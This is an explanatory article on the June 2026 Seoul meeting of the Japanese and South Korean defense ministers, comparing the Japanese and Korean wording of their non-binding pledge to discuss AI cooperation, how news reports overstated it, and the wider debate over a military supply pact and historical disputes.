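# The June 2026 agreement between the Japanese and South Korean defense ministers to cooperate on AI

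## The Seoul meeting and how the two countries came to it

On Sunday, June 28, 2026, Japan's defense minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, and South Korea's, Ahn Gyu-back, met in Seoul and issued a joint press statement on cooperation between their armed forces. They reaffirmed their commitment to a Korean Peninsula free of nuclear weapons and agreed to keep working together, both bilaterally and with the United States. They also agreed to develop exchanges between their air forces' aerobatic teams and search and rescue exercises between their navies, and to hold discussions on cooperation in advanced science and technology, including artificial intelligence (AI). Several news outlets mentioned AI in their headlines. The statement is a political declaration and does not legally bind either government.

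Jeon (2026), in *South Korea, Japan defense chiefs reaffirm Korean Peninsula denuclearization at Seoul talks*, outlined the ministers' statement point by point. The ministers first listed what they considered achievements: regular visits and meetings between them, the return of the naval rescue exercise after about nine years, and progress in talks on AI between the "defense authorities", meaning the two defense ministries and their officials. They then set out their plans, nearly all of which extend existing work, so the statement is easier to understand as part of a series of meetings than as a new agreement.

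Koizumi, a son of the former prime minister Junichiro Koizumi, became defense minister in the autumn of 2025 under Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi. Ahn serves President Lee Jae Myung, who took office in June 2025. Both ministers are elected politicians, and they have made a show of personal friendship. On the Saturday before the talks, Koizumi paid respects at the Seoul National Cemetery, then flew in Ahn's helicopter to Wonju Air Base, where the South Korean aerobatic team invited him into a cockpit. After Sunday morning's talks, Ahn gave him a framed clipping from a South Korean military newspaper about his father's visits to the country in 2002 and 2005. In the afternoon they met students and young professionals in Ahn's constituency in Seoul and played table tennis as doubles partners against some of them. The ministers had played each other in January in Koizumi's home town of Yokosuka,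 a naval port near Tokyo.

The South Korean government has a practical reason to want the events that surrounded the short text. Officials in Seoul hold that direct military exchanges with Japan require public understanding and persuasion, as The Korea Times noted in *Defense ministers of Korea, Japan to hold talks for deeper cooperation* (2026), because Japan's past rule of Korea still makes many people uneasy. A table tennis match is one way to get the public used to seeing the two ministers on the same side.

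### Two American allies without an alliance of their own

Japan ruled Korea as a colony from 1910 until its defeat in the Second World War in 1945. Korea then split into two states, which fought a war from 1950 to 1953. The fighting ended with an armistice but no peace treaty followed, so North and South remain technically at war. Japan and South Korea opened diplomatic relations only in 1965, under a treaty that Park Chung-hee, South Korea's ruler at the time, forced through the National Assembly. He put down demonstrations against it with martial law. Japan provided $300 million as compensation and another $200 million in credit.

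Despite the money, the two countries still quarrel over the Korean women whom the Japanese military forced to work in its brothels during the war. They also dispute a group of islets that South Korea controls and Japan claims, called Dokdo in Korean and Takeshima in Japanese. The Straits Times, in *South Korea, Japan reaffirm pledge to denuclearise Korean peninsula* (2026), attributed the weak cooperation between the two militaries to tensions left over from colonial rule.

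Both countries are treaty allies of the United States and host American troops, but neither has promised to defend the other. They have to negotiate separately each kind of cooperation that allies normally take for granted, such as joint exercises and annual ministers' meetings, and a political quarrel can end it. In 2019 Tokyo restricted exports of semiconductor materials to South Korea, and Seoul responded by moving to end GSOMIA, the 2016 pact under which the two governments exchange classified military information. Relations have improved since 2022, with American encouragement. According to *South Korea, Japan reaffirm denuclearization goal, closer defense ties*, a Reuters report on the Seoul talks published by Japan Today, Lee and Takaichi have both continued the policy of improving ties.

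North Korea is the main reason Japan and South Korea are drawing closer. The Straits Times reported that its leader, Kim Jong Un, promised in June 2026 to arm his navy with nuclear weapons and build larger warships. Since a summit with US President Donald Trump collapsed in 2019, his government has repeatedly called its status as a nuclear power irreversible. North Korea's growing military cooperation with Russia has added to the worry in Tokyo and Seoul.

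### The meetings before June

For years the two countries' defense ministers rarely visited each other. A South Korean minister's trip to Japan in July 2024 was the first in 15 years. Gen Nakatani, Koizumi's predecessor, made the return visit on September 8 and 9, 2025. He met Ahn in Seoul and spoke at the Seoul Defense Dialogue, the annual security forum of South Korea's defense ministry. The two ministers agreed to improve communication, including through mutual visits, according to The Nation's *Japan, S. Korea defense ministers agree to boost communication* (2025).

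Koizumi arrived less than ten months after the last visit to Seoul by a Japanese defense minister. Nakatani, who held the post in both 2015 and 2025, went there each time. Japan's Ministry of Defense, in *Defense Minister Nakatani's Visit to the Republic of Korea* (2025), listed a bilateral ministerial meeting first among the events of the 2025 trip and called the visit the first in ten years. Some reports on Koizumi's trip overlooked it. Park (2026), in *Korea, Japan defense chiefs agree to cooperate on AI*, incorrectly wrote that no Japanese defense minister had come to South Korea for bilateral talks in 11 years, and gave Nakatani's September 2015 visit as the last. A summary of The Japan Times' *Koizumi holds rare talks in Seoul with South Korean defense chief* repeated the 11-year figure.

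Koizumi told reporters in Seoul that the two countries' defense ministers had exchanged visits within a single year only twice before, and not for 23 years (Japan's Ministry of Defense, *Extraordinary Press Conference by Defense Minister Koizumi on Sunday, June 28, 2026*, 2026).

He and Ahn first met on November 1, 2025, in Malaysia, alongside a meeting of Southeast Asian defense ministers and their partners. They agreed to carry out what Ahn and Nakatani had settled in September, beginning with regular consultations and exchanges of personnel. Japan's Ministry of Defense, in *Japan-ROK Defense Ministerial Meeting* (2025), recorded serious concern about North Korea's weapons and its military cooperation with Russia. South Korea's Ministry of National Defense, in *S. Korea–Japan Defense Ministerial Meeting* (2025), mentioned the nuclear and missile threat but not Russia.

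Most of what the ministers announced in Seoul goes back to their meeting in Yokosuka on January 30, 2026, about two weeks after Lee and Takaichi held a summit in Nara. In Yokosuka, Ahn and Koizumi agreed to visit each other's countries in turn and to hold a ministerial meeting every year. They also agreed to resume the naval search and rescue exercise, to expand exchanges between units and individual personnel, and to have their officials explore cooperation on AI, unmanned systems (drones and other vehicles without a crew) and outer space. Koizumi pointed to an exchange already held that month between students at the officer school of Japan's ground forces and cadets at the Korea Army Academy at Yeongcheon, as Japan's Ministry of Defense's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Koizumi on Friday, January 30, 2026* (2026) records.

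In a 35-minute video call on April 8, the ministers discussed the situation around Iran and recent North Korean missile launches. Koizumi thanked Ahn for the South Korean air force's help in transporting Japanese nationals, according to Japan's Ministry of Defense's *Japan-ROK Defense Ministerial Video Conference* (2026). The air force provided this help while the ministers were still planning exercises.

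On May 7, vice-ministers and senior officials from the two countries' foreign and defense ministries met in Seoul for the 14th round of their security policy talks. Earlier rounds had been held one rank lower, among directors-general. The foreign ministers agreed to set up the talks in 1997, and the first round followed in 1998. Rounds have averaged about one every two years, but with long breaks, because the two governments have suspended and resumed the talks as relations worsened and recovered, according to The Asia Business Daily's *South Korea and Japan Hold First Vice Ministerial Security Talks* (2026). The previous round was in Tokyo in November 2024. The higher rank shows that both governments wanted more from the talks, but the past breaks are a reason not to assume that they will now be held regularly.

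Ahn and Koizumi met again on May 30 in Singapore, at the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual security conference. They set the rescue exercise for June and agreed to arrange an early visit by Koizumi to South Korea, as Japan's Ministry of Defense reported in *Japan-ROK Defense Ministerial Meeting* (2026). They also discussed a military supply pact, which Japan wants and on which Ahn urged caution. Koizumi visited Seoul four weeks later.

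Both sides counted the June talks as the sixth between Koizumi and Ahn. Only four were face to face, in Malaysia, Yokosuka, Singapore and Seoul. The other two appear to be the April video call and a December 2025 phone call mentioned in The Korea Times article *Japan's defense chief in Korea for deeper defense ties* (2026). Reuters described the June talks as the sixth round between the two countries, which cannot be right, since earlier ministers had also met.

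Six conversations in eight months is a fast pace for these two governments. But relations between their defense authorities had soured over Koizumi's August visit to the Yasukuni Shrine by the time he and Ahn spoke again by video on September 15, according to The Korea Herald's *Defense chiefs of S. Korea, Japan agree on defense cooperation* (2026).

### The items other than AI

The ministers reaffirmed their commitment to the "complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula", but the published passages contain no new step toward it. Given Kim's promises that same month, neither minister can have expected an early result. By repeating the phrase, the two governments show each other publicly that neither has come to accept North Korea as a nuclear power.

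They paired it with a promise to continue trilateral security cooperation with the United States. The two governments see that cooperation somewhat differently. Jeon's outline of the statement doesn't mention China or Russia. At his own press conference that afternoon, Koizumi brought up a joint flight by Chinese and Russian bombers the day before. He called such flights a demonstration of force against Japan and said that he and Ahn had exchanged information about this one. The Asia Business Daily had observed in May that Tokyo was more willing than Seoul to join an American effort to deter China as well as North Korea. The statement's reference to peace in "the region" was compatible with both views.

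Koizumi also listed discussions on cooperation in defense equipment and technology, in light of changes in Japan's policy on transferring such equipment abroad. Jeon's outline did not include this item.

In June the ministers also agreed to build on an exchange between their air forces' aerobatic display teams, South Korea's Black Eagles and Japan's Blue Impulse. Pilots from the two teams had met on January 28, two days before the Yokosuka meeting, when the Black Eagles stopped to refuel at Naha, a Japanese air base in Okinawa, on their way to a defense show in Saudi Arabia. Japanese forces had never before refueled a South Korean military aircraft. The stop also eased some of the strain caused by Japan's refusal to give the team the same help in November 2025.

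It is unclear how far the two countries will build on the refueling. Japanese media had reported before the June talks that regular refueling support was under consideration. Yu (2026) reported in *South Korea, Japan agree to deepen defense ties, expand aerobatic team exchanges* that South Korea's defense ministry said afterwards it had made no decision on regular stopovers or refueling. Observers cited by The Korea Times thought Japan was trying to make room for wider military cooperation later, while Seoul stayed cautious. A display team is a sensible place to try this cooperation because its aircraft are flying to public shows, yet refueling them still requires the two air forces to coordinate clearances, fuel and ground crews.

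In the search and rescue exercise (SAREX), South Korea's navy and Japan's (the Maritime Self-Defense Force) practice helping people after an accident at sea. They held no such exercise between 2017 and 2026. During that period, the two countries had a bitter dispute over a radar incident between a South Korean warship and a Japanese patrol plane in December 2018.

Ahn and Koizumi had agreed to revive these drills in January, according to *South Korea, Japan defence ministers agree to upgrade cooperation* (2026), a Reuters report carried by DZRH News. The navies held the exercise on June 7, three weeks before the Seoul talks, according to Park's account of the statement. In Seoul, the ministers agreed to develop the exercise further so that the two navies train for a wider range of accidents at sea. Reuters's report on the Seoul talks wrongly said that the ministers agreed on June 28 to "revive"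 the drills.

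## What the ministers agreed about AI, in the wording of each side

AI comes up twice in the June 28 statement. The ministers praised the discussions their defense authorities had held on AI, and they agreed that the two countries would keep discussing AI and other advanced technology. They did not agree to develop, buy or use any AI system together. Some news coverage gave a different impression, mostly because translators and headline writers shortened "discussions on cooperation" to "cooperation".

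### The June clause in Japanese and Korean

*日韓防衛相共同プレスステートメント* ("Joint press statement by the Japanese and South Korean defense ministers", 2026), published by Japan's Ministry of Defense, gives the full Japanese version in six short paragraphs. In the third, the ministers praised several achievements, including the defense authorities' discussions on AI. In the fifth, they agreed to continue an "exchange of views" (意見交換) between the two countries on AI and other advanced fields. The same sentence also covers the aerobatic teams and the rescue exercise.

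In the Korean version of the same clause, as quoted by South Korean media, the ministers agreed to push ahead with discussions (논의를 추진) on cooperation in advanced science and technology, such as AI. The wording appears in Pressian's *한일 국방장관 회담…"특수비행팀 교류·해양구조훈련 등 교류협력 강화"* (2026), a report by Yonhap, South Korea's main news agency.

The Korean wording is slightly more active, since its verb suggests moving something forward, while the Japanese verb only means continuing. The Japanese term for the future talks, an "exchange of views", is also looser than a discussion because nobody expects it to produce a result. The Japanese drafters used the ordinary word for discussion (議論) for the talks already held, so they may have chosen the softer term on purpose, though it may equally be routine diplomatic phrasing. Koizumi used the same wording at his press conference that afternoon, when he spoke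 of continuing to exchange views on AI and other areas.

A bigger difference concerns the AI talks already held. Herald Business, in *Search-and-rescue drills resume; AI cooperation to be pursued*, listed "progress" in those talks among the ministers' achievements, and so did Jeon's outline. The Japanese text doesn't use that word at the same point, where the ministers praised the fact that discussions took place. According to Japan's Ministry of Defense, Koizumi used "steady progress" to describe defense cooperation as a whole and gave the AI discussions as one example. The Japanese wording is the safer guide to what both governments would endorse, because officials can hold discussions without making progress.

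### How news reports described it

The ministers' statement does not support the claim of joint development that opens Park's article in The Korea Times. Under a headline about an agreement to cooperate on AI, Park first described the two countries as cooperating "in developing" AI for defense. Three paragraphs later, Park quoted the statement, in which the ministers agreed only to "continuing discussions on cooperating" in such technology.

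Yu described an agreement "to pursue bilateral discussions on cooperation", which is the closest wording to the Korean. The publisher, Herald, used AI translation services to help produce that English page.

Yonhap's English report went further than its Korean one. In the version carried by Bernama, *S. Korea, Japan Agree To Continue Defence Exchanges, Cooperation, Including In AI* (2026), the ministers agreed "to push for greater cooperation" in advanced fields. In Yonhap's Korean report, they agreed to push for discussions.

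Other outlets also went further than the ministers' wording. Seoul Shinmun, in *서울서 만난 한일 국방장관 “특수비행팀 교류·AI 협력 확대”* (2026), reported that the ministers would expand AI cooperation. News On Japan ran a similar headline, *Japan and South Korea Agree to Strengthen AI and Training*, but the article reported only that the ministers welcomed the AI discussions and meant to develop cooperation further. Lee (2026), in *Korea and Japan Defense Ministers Agree to Expand AI and Security Cooperation*, also wrote for the South Korean government's own news service that the two sides had agreed to strengthen cooperation in AI and other technology.

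Some outlets gave AI much less attention. AsiaOne's *South Korea, Japan reaffirm denuclearisation goal, closer defence ties* (2026) led with nuclear weapons and the rescue drills. *Japan, S. Korea Defense Chiefs Pledge Efforts to Enhance Exchanges* (2026), a report by the Japanese agency Jiji Press that Adnkronos carried, did not mention AI. Neither did the Japanese ministry's English summary of the trip, *Defense Minister Koizumi’s Visit to the Republic of Korea (Overview)* (2026). The idea of an "AI agreement" came largely from South Korean coverage.

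### Defense equipment, which Koizumi announced alone

At his press conference, Koizumi covered the items in nearly the same order as the joint statement, but between the rescue exercise and AI he added the discussions on defense equipment and technology. Jiji Press also reported that the ministers had decided to advance talks on equipment.

The full Japanese text of the statement contains nothing about equipment. Neither do the reports by Yu and Pressian, which both relied on the South Korean ministry's announcement. Neither government has publicly explained the difference. Seoul may have preferred to keep the subject out of a joint text, or the ministers may have discussed it too briefly to include it.

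Joint development of a military AI system would normally count as equipment and technology cooperation. That makes such cooperation the item closest to what Park's first sentence described, but the sources for it are Koizumi's account and the Japanese press. The item that both ministers endorsed is about exchanging views.

### Four texts in thirteen months

The June clause was the ministers' third on AI, after those in their joint statements of September 2025 and January 2026. Vice ministers took up the subject again in October 2026.

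| Date | Who agreed | Fields they named | What they agreed to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 8, 2025 | Ministers Nakatani and Ahn | AI, unmanned systems, space | Explore the possibility of cooperation |
| January 30, 2026 | Ministers Koizumi and Ahn | AI, unmanned systems, space | Hold discussions between the defense authorities to explore cooperation |
| June 28, 2026 | Ministers Koizumi and Ahn | AI and other advanced technology | Continue exchanging views (Japanese text) or push ahead with discussions (Korean text) |
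| October 9, 2026 | Vice ministers Ando and Lee | AI, unmanned systems | Push for cooperation and exchanges, according to Seoul |

In September 2025 the two sides' accounts matched. Japan's Ministry of Defense's *日韓防衛相共同プレスステートメント* (2025) describes the ministers as looking for possible cooperation that would be "future-oriented" and benefit both countries. Nakatani told reporters the same thing that afternoon, according to Japan's Ministry of Defense's *Extraordinary Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani on Monday, September 8, 2025* (2025). On the Korean side, The Asia Business Daily's *South Korea and Japan Defense Ministers* also described them as exploring opportunities, though under a subheading about strengthening cooperation. At that stage the ministers had not promised to hold a meeting about AI.

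They did so in January. In the Yokosuka statement, published by Japan's Ministry of Defense as *日韓防衛相共同プレスステートメント* (2026), the ministers confirmed that their defense authorities would hold discussions to explore cooperation in the same three fields. This was the largest step of the four, because it turned a general interest into a task for particular ministries. Reporters also overstated it. Reuters, in a story on Chronicle.lu (2026), attributed to South Korea's defense ministry a plan to work together on "incorporating" AI and unmanned weapon systems. The Japanese text does not include a plan to incorporate anything or use the word "weapon".

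The ministers praised discussions that had taken place, so by June the officials had done at least some of what the ministers had asked. But the ministers didn't announce any result or set the officials a harder task. They also stopped naming unmanned systems and space, which now fell under "other" advanced technology. This suggests that AI was the field in which the officials had something to report, though it doesn't show that either side had lost interest in drones.

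Lee Doo-hee, South Korea's vice defense minister, visited Tokyo on October 8 and 9 at the invitation of Atsushi Ando, Japan's vice minister of defense for international affairs. They agreed to push for cooperation and exchanges in fields such as AI and unmanned systems, according to The Korea Herald's *Senior defense officials of S. Korea, Japan reaffirm cooperation* (2026), a Yonhap report based on an announcement by Seoul's defense ministry. This sounds stronger than the June clause, but Yonhap may have overstated the agreement, as it did in June when it wrote "push for greater cooperation" although the Korean text had the ministers pushing only for discussions.

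In October, unmanned systems returned to the list, and the discussions were now between vice ministers, who could direct their ministries' work. They kept AI on the list despite the quarrel over Koizumi's August visit to the Yasukuni Shrine in Tokyo, which honors Japan's war dead, including convicted war criminals.

### The discussions held before June

Neither defense ministry appears to have published the date, place or agenda of the AI discussions that the ministers praised, or the names and ranks of the officials who took part. It is also unclear how many discussions there were, because the Japanese phrase could refer to one or several. They probably took place between January 30, when the ministers said such discussions would be held, and June 28.

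Ministers and senior officials met several times in those five months, but the published accounts, including that of the April video call, do not link any of the meetings to AI. The security policy talks on May 7 dealt mainly with the Korean Peninsula, the Middle East and cooperation with the United States, according to The Asia Business Daily. Reports disagree on which Japanese defense official took part. The Asia Business Daily named Koji Gano, a defense counselor, while the October Yonhap report named Ando as the official who traveled to Seoul for the talks.

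In Singapore on May 30, the ministers welcomed "active exchanges" between their defense authorities since January, according to the Japanese Ministry of Defense release *日韓防衛相会談について* (2026). Those exchanges could have included the AI discussions, but the release does not mention AI. The Japanese release on a September 8 meeting between Ando and Lee in Seoul, *Vice Minister Ando’s Participation in the Seoul Defense Dialogue (Overview)* (2026), does not mention AI either. It covers regional security and cooperation with South Korea and the United States in two sentences.

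AI may have come up at these meetings even though the releases don't mention it. The releases are short and leave out a lot. The Japanese ministry also left AI out of its English summary of the June visit, when the ministers certainly discussed it.

The two foreign ministries were much more open about their own talks. On February 5, six days after the Yokosuka meeting, they held their first working-level meeting on AI in Tokyo. In *The First ROK-Japan Foreign Ministries' AI Working Level Meeting Held* (2026), South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs named the officials in charge as Shin Dong-min, director of its international AI diplomacy division, and Akira Kadomoto, director of the Japanese ministry's economic diplomacy strategy division. These cannot be the talks that the defense ministers praised, because the June statement refers to discussions between defense authorities.

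Defense ministries usually disclose less than foreign ministries. Asked about the military supply pact that Japan wants, an official said South Korea's defense ministry was "limited in disclosing specific details" of its defense consultations, Herald Business reported in *Air force, navy and AI cooperation to expand*. The same habit would explain the lack of detail about AI, which leaves outsiders unable to tell a serious technical exchange from a single introductory meeting.

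### Why the statement does not bind either government

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is a written agreement between states governed by international law, whatever the states call it. Calling a text a "press statement" therefore doesn't settle whether it is binding. In 1978 the International Court of Justice held that a joint communiqué could in principle be a binding agreement, depending on its terms and circumstances. The court examined a communiqué by the prime ministers of Greece and Turkey and found that they had not committed themselves to bring their dispute before it.

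The June statement reports, in the past tense, what the two ministers discussed. The Japanese verb it uses, 一致しました, means that their views coincided, and the ministry's English translators usually write "concurred". The published Japanese text has no signatures, no date of entry into force and no procedure for withdrawal. It also lacks the usual treaty clause on whether both language versions carry equal weight, which would matter if anyone had to enforce the difference between "exchange of views" and "discussions".

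The AI clause also lacks practical signs of a commitment, with no named project, funding or date for the next discussion. The ministers did not specify a use for the technology, which could be anything from translating documents to choosing targets. Yonhap interpreted the aerobatic and rescue items as a preference for non-combat activities, which South Koreans find less sensitive. The AI clause shows no such preference, because it covers both combat and non-combat uses.

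The June text is vaguer than the January one about who is responsible. In January the ministers assigned the discussions to the defense authorities, but in June they agreed to continue exchanging views "between Japan and South Korea", without naming a ministry, an office or a working group.

South Korea signed a different kind of document with Canada on February 25, 2026. It lets the two countries exchange classified military and defense information, requires them to protect it, and creates a legal framework for closer cooperation, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL, 2026). Japan and South Korea have such a pact, GSOMIA. Seoul had to take formal steps when it sought to end that pact in 2019, whereas either government could end the AI talks by not arranging another meeting.

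A political declaration can still produce results. The rescue exercise and Koizumi's trip to Seoul fulfilled promises the ministers made in January, in an equally non-binding text. Those promises were specific enough to check. On AI, the ministers had promised only to hold discussions, and their own statements are the only public evidence that officials did so.

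## The arguments for and against closer defense ties

The arguments around the June meeting were about military ties in general and had little to do with AI. Protesters outside South Korea's defense ministry objected to the two ministers meeting at all. Politicians and analysts argued mostly about an Acquisition and Cross-Servicing Agreement (ACSA), a pact Japan wants that would let the two militaries provide each other with fuel, food, ammunition and transport. South Korea has put it off since 2012, and the June statement does not mention it.

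### The governments' case

The two governments agree in principle that cooperation is important. Two days before the Seoul talks, Koizumi told reporters that cooperation with South Korea and with the United States was "more important than ever", according to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Koizumi on Friday, June 26, 2026* (2026). Choi, Seong and Seo (2026) reported that President Lee used nearly the same words at a summit with Takaichi in Andong on May 19. But the two governments clearly expect different things from military cooperation, as 유 (2026), in *[뉴스 분석] 한·일 상호군수지원협정(ACSA) 체결에 양국 시각 차이 배경은* ("What lies behind the two countries' different views on an ACSA"), observed the day after the talks.

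The threat from North Korea is both governments' best argument for closer defense ties. Its missiles can reach both countries, and neither can easily track a whole flight alone. South Korean radars are close to the launch sites, while Japanese ships and radars are better placed to follow a missile that comes down in the sea between Korea and Japan. North Korea launched ballistic missiles on April 8, the same day Koizumi and Ahn spoke by video, according to Jiji Press' *Japan, S. Korea Defense Chiefs Agree to Keep Working Together* (2026).

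North Korea's ties with Russia strengthen the case for closer defense ties, because Tokyo and Seoul can no longer count on the UN Security Council to pressure Pyongyang. In March 2024 Russia used its veto to end the work of the UN experts who monitored sanctions against North Korea.

A South Korean skeptic could answer that the country is already allied with the United States and can already share missile data with Japan through GSOMIA. More visible cooperation might also harden the North's position just when Lee wants to negotiate a freeze on its nuclear and missile programs. But Lee's account suggests that there is little goodwill to lose. He said at a press conference on June 8 that relations with the North could "hardly get any worse" and that Pyongyang had in effect shut the door to engagement (Bahk, 2026, *President reaffirms phased approach toward NK denuclearization*).

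Koizumi's other example was the Chinese and Russian bomber flight of June 27. According to Japan's Ministry of Defense, he told reporters that such flights showed that military activity around Japan was "expanding and intensifying".

An earlier flight shows why the two air forces need to talk. In July 2019, during the first joint Chinese and Russian bomber patrol, a Russian military plane entered the airspace around islets that both Japan and South Korea claim. South Korean fighters fired warning shots. Japan protested to both Moscow and Seoul because it regards the airspace as its own. Regular contact between ministers might keep the two American allies from quarreling during a Russian incursion, though it would not settle who owns the islets.

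Still, the bombers are a better argument in Tokyo than in Seoul, and the joint statement leaves them out.

Both ministers also value the meetings themselves. Ahn opened the June talks by saying that a path forms where people walk often enough, according to Yu. The South Korean airlift of Japanese nationals and the refueling at Naha are some evidence that regular contact builds cooperation. It did not prevent the August quarrel over Yasukuni, after which Koizumi missed the Seoul Defense Dialogue, as Herald Business reported. But on September 15 he and Ahn again agreed that the two countries needed defense cooperation, according to The Korea Herald.

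### The supply pact that Japan wants

An ACSA sets out in advance how one military can ask another for supplies and how it will pay for or replace them. It does not oblige either side to fight. The *2020 Defence White Paper* from South Korea's Ministry of National Defense listed 17 ACSA partners, including the United States, Australia, Britain, Cambodia and Mongolia. Japan has 11, including the United States, Australia and Britain. Seoul therefore objects specifically to signing an ACSA with Japan.

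Kim (2026), in *A Japan-South Korea ACSA Should Be Limited, Practical, and Politically Sustainable*, made a detailed case for an acquisition and cross-servicing agreement (ACSA) between the two countries. In a new Korean war, Kim argues, American reinforcements would come partly from Japan, and bases there such as Yokosuka and Kadena would handle refueling, repairs and medical evacuation. South Korea would be the main battlefield and has little territory far from the front, so its defense would depend on supplies and workshops in Japan. A pact would let Seoul arrange that help directly with Tokyo instead of going through Washington. Kim thinks the pact would matter most if China put pressure on Taiwan while North Korea threatened the South, because American forces would then have two crises to supply.

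Part of this benefit exists already, because the United States has its own supply pacts with both countries. American troops on their way to Korea can draw on Japanese fuel without a new agreement, but South Korean forces lack such a procedure. In December 2013, South Korean peacekeepers in South Sudan were short of ammunition as fighting came closer, and Japanese troops there gave them 10,000 rounds through the United Nations. The two governments then gave different accounts of the request, which led to diplomatic tension. Kim says a pact would help them avoid such tension.

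Tokyo and Seoul had tried to agree on a pact before that. They began talks on both an ACSA and GSOMIA in January 2011, according to 林 (2014), *「日韓軍事情報包括保護協定（日韓 GSOMIA）締結延期の要因分析」*, a Japanese naval staff college journal article on why GSOMIA was delayed. In June 2012 the South Korean government called off the GSOMIA signing about an hour before it was due. The ACSA failed the same year. Park attributed its failure to a fierce public backlash, driven by fear that the pact would lead to Japan's Self-Defense Forces entering Korean territory.

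The governments signed GSOMIA in 2016, but not an ACSA. One likely reason is that officials can exchange information privately, whereas a Japanese ship unloading ammunition in a South Korean port would attract news coverage.

Japan took up the pact again in the spring of 2026. According to The Korea Times' *S. Korea not considering military logistics support pact with Japan* (2026), Japan hopes an ACSA would improve coordination with South Korea and the United States and help deter North Korea and China. On May 8, a day after the vice-ministers' talks in Seoul, a South Korean defense official said the government was "not considering" signing one. But later that month in Singapore, Ahn confirmed that he and Koizumi had discussed the pact. Choi's *South Korea and Japan eye military logistics pact. Should China be wary?* notes that Ahn was the first senior South Korean defense official to acknowledge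 such discussions.

The South Korean defense ministry still called the pact premature. At the Singapore conference, Koizumi said that any further progress "must be supported by the Korean people", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ahn Gyubaek*. On June 25, however, Ryota Takeda, who leads a cross-party group of Japanese lawmakers that promotes ties with South Korea, called for defense cooperation close enough to make an ACSA possible, the South Korean news site Newspim (2026) reported. Takeda was due to meet Lee in South Korea the next day.

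Lee had by then gone further than the South Korean defense ministry. At the June 8 press conference, he said he had told Takaichi that there was "a practical necessity" for an ACSA but that many South Koreans still found it emotionally hard to accept, according to Ji (2026), in *South Korea President Lee calls for fundamental fixes after ballot fiasco*. He had also told Takaichi that saying so would cause trouble at home. Jiji Press' *S. Korean President Mentions Need for ACSA with Japan* noted that Lee had never before publicly acknowledged a need for the agreement.

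It was striking that Lee called the pact useful, and his endorsement carries more weight than another from Tokyo because of his past criticism. In March 2023, as opposition leader, he called a summit between President Yoon Suk Yeol and Japan's prime minister "the most shameful and devastating moment" in South Korea's diplomatic history, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jae-myung*.

The statement did not mention the pact, and accounts differ on how far the ministers discussed it on June 28. *S. Korea-Japan defense ties deepen, but ACSA gap persists* (Jeon, 2026) reports that Japan raised it even though it was not on the official agenda. A Japanese defense official told Jiji Press that the meeting was meant to "create an environment" for cooperation, and Jiji took this to mean that the pact was not a major topic. Both accounts could be true. The Jiji report, which Adnkronos carried,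 also said that the ministers spent the afternoon with students and young professionals partly to help them understand the issues around an ACSA.

### What South Korean opponents object to

Although Lee sees a need for the pact, he has also explained the resistance to it. At the press conference, he compared South Koreans to a person who has to become friends with someone who once assaulted them. "This is not about money. It is about sentiment," Lee said, according to Bahk. Lee believes deeper military cooperation has to wait for a sincere Japanese apology for colonial rule. Newspim reported that Foreign Minister Cho Hyun also told Koizumi on June 28 that security cooperation was a matter of national sentiment.

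The usual Japanese reply is that Tokyo has already apologized. In a 1998 joint declaration with South Korea, Prime Minister Keizo Obuchi expressed remorse and a heartfelt apology for colonial rule. Many South Koreans doubt such apologies because Japanese ministers have kept visiting the Yasukuni shrine. Lee's demand is therefore hard to satisfy with another statement, since a future minister could undo it by visiting the shrine. But Lee also said that disputes over history and territory should not make South Korea "give up everything else", according to Ji. That position leaves room for rescue exercises and AI talks now, and for the supply pact once the public is ready.

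It is hard to tell how many South Koreans feel as Lee described, because neither Bahk nor Ji reports any poll figures from the press conference. Poll results would also depend heavily on the question asked. People who approve of "security cooperation" against North Korea might still oppose Japanese troops delivering ammunition, so a useful poll would have to ask about the two separately.

Protesters rallied outside the defense ministry on June 28 with signs that read "Stop military cooperation between South Korea and Japan", according to Associated Press photo captions that the Bulgarian news agency BTA (2026) carried. The captions do not include the names of the groups that took part, an estimate of the crowd's size or any specific demand about AI or the supply pact.

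In March 2023, an estimated 20,000 people rallied in central Seoul against Yoon's policy toward Japan, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Seoul Downtown 'Anti-Japan Summit Protest'... Lee Jae-myung "Only Giving Away"*. The organizers, who included a coalition called Korea-Japan History Justice and Peace Action, wanted Yoon to scrap a settlement on wartime forced labor and objected to military cooperation with Japan and the United States. It is unclear whether the same groups organized the 2026 protest.

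#### Japanese forces on Korean soil

The fear that stopped the pact in 2012 still accounts for much of Seoul's caution. Kim proposes to address it by writing limits into the agreement. Japanese forces could not enter South Korean territory, waters or airspace without Seoul's request and explicit consent. The pact would at first cover mainly non-combat support such as fuel, food and medical help, and ammunition and weapons would need separate approval. The government would also have to report the agreement to the National Assembly.

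These safeguards would address the legal side of the fear. Japan would need South Korea's consent to send troops there with or without an ACSA. But many opponents distrust their own future governments as well as Japan's. A South Korean president could give consent quickly in a crisis, and under Kim's proposal the National Assembly would receive a report but not necessarily vote. Requiring a vote before any Japanese unit arrived would reassure skeptics more, but it would slow down help that the South might need within hours.

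#### Dokdo and Takeshima

South Korea has kept police on the disputed islets since the 1950s. Japan incorporated the islets into one of its prefectures in 1905, five years before it annexed Korea, so many South Koreans see Japan's claim as a legacy of colonization. Tokyo says its sovereignty dates back to the 17th century and has proposed taking the matter to the International Court of Justice. Seoul refuses because it says there is no dispute to settle.

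Opponents of defense ties can object that South Korea would be helping to strengthen the armed forces of a country that claims the islets, which South Korea holds. Supporters can reply that Japan has pressed its claim through diplomacy, and that the two countries have traded and shared intelligence for years without giving up their positions on the islets.

Even so, the dispute has already interfered with small acts of military cooperation. In November 2025 Japan refused to refuel the Black Eagles, a South Korean display team, citing the team's earlier training near the islets, according to Park. Tokyo usually presents South Korean opinion as the obstacle to closer ties, but in this case the objection came from Japan. In February 2026 Seoul protested against a Japanese event commemorating the islets, Reuters reported.

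#### A bloc against China

Some South Koreans oppose closer security ties because they could damage relations with China, according to Choi. They worry that cooperation aimed at North Korea will draw South Korea into an American and Japanese effort to contain Beijing, and perhaps into a war over Taiwan. President Lee has not endorsed that fear, but he told the June 8 press conference that Northeast Asia should move in the long run toward a multilateral security system, which is a different goal from a tighter grouping with Japan and the United States.

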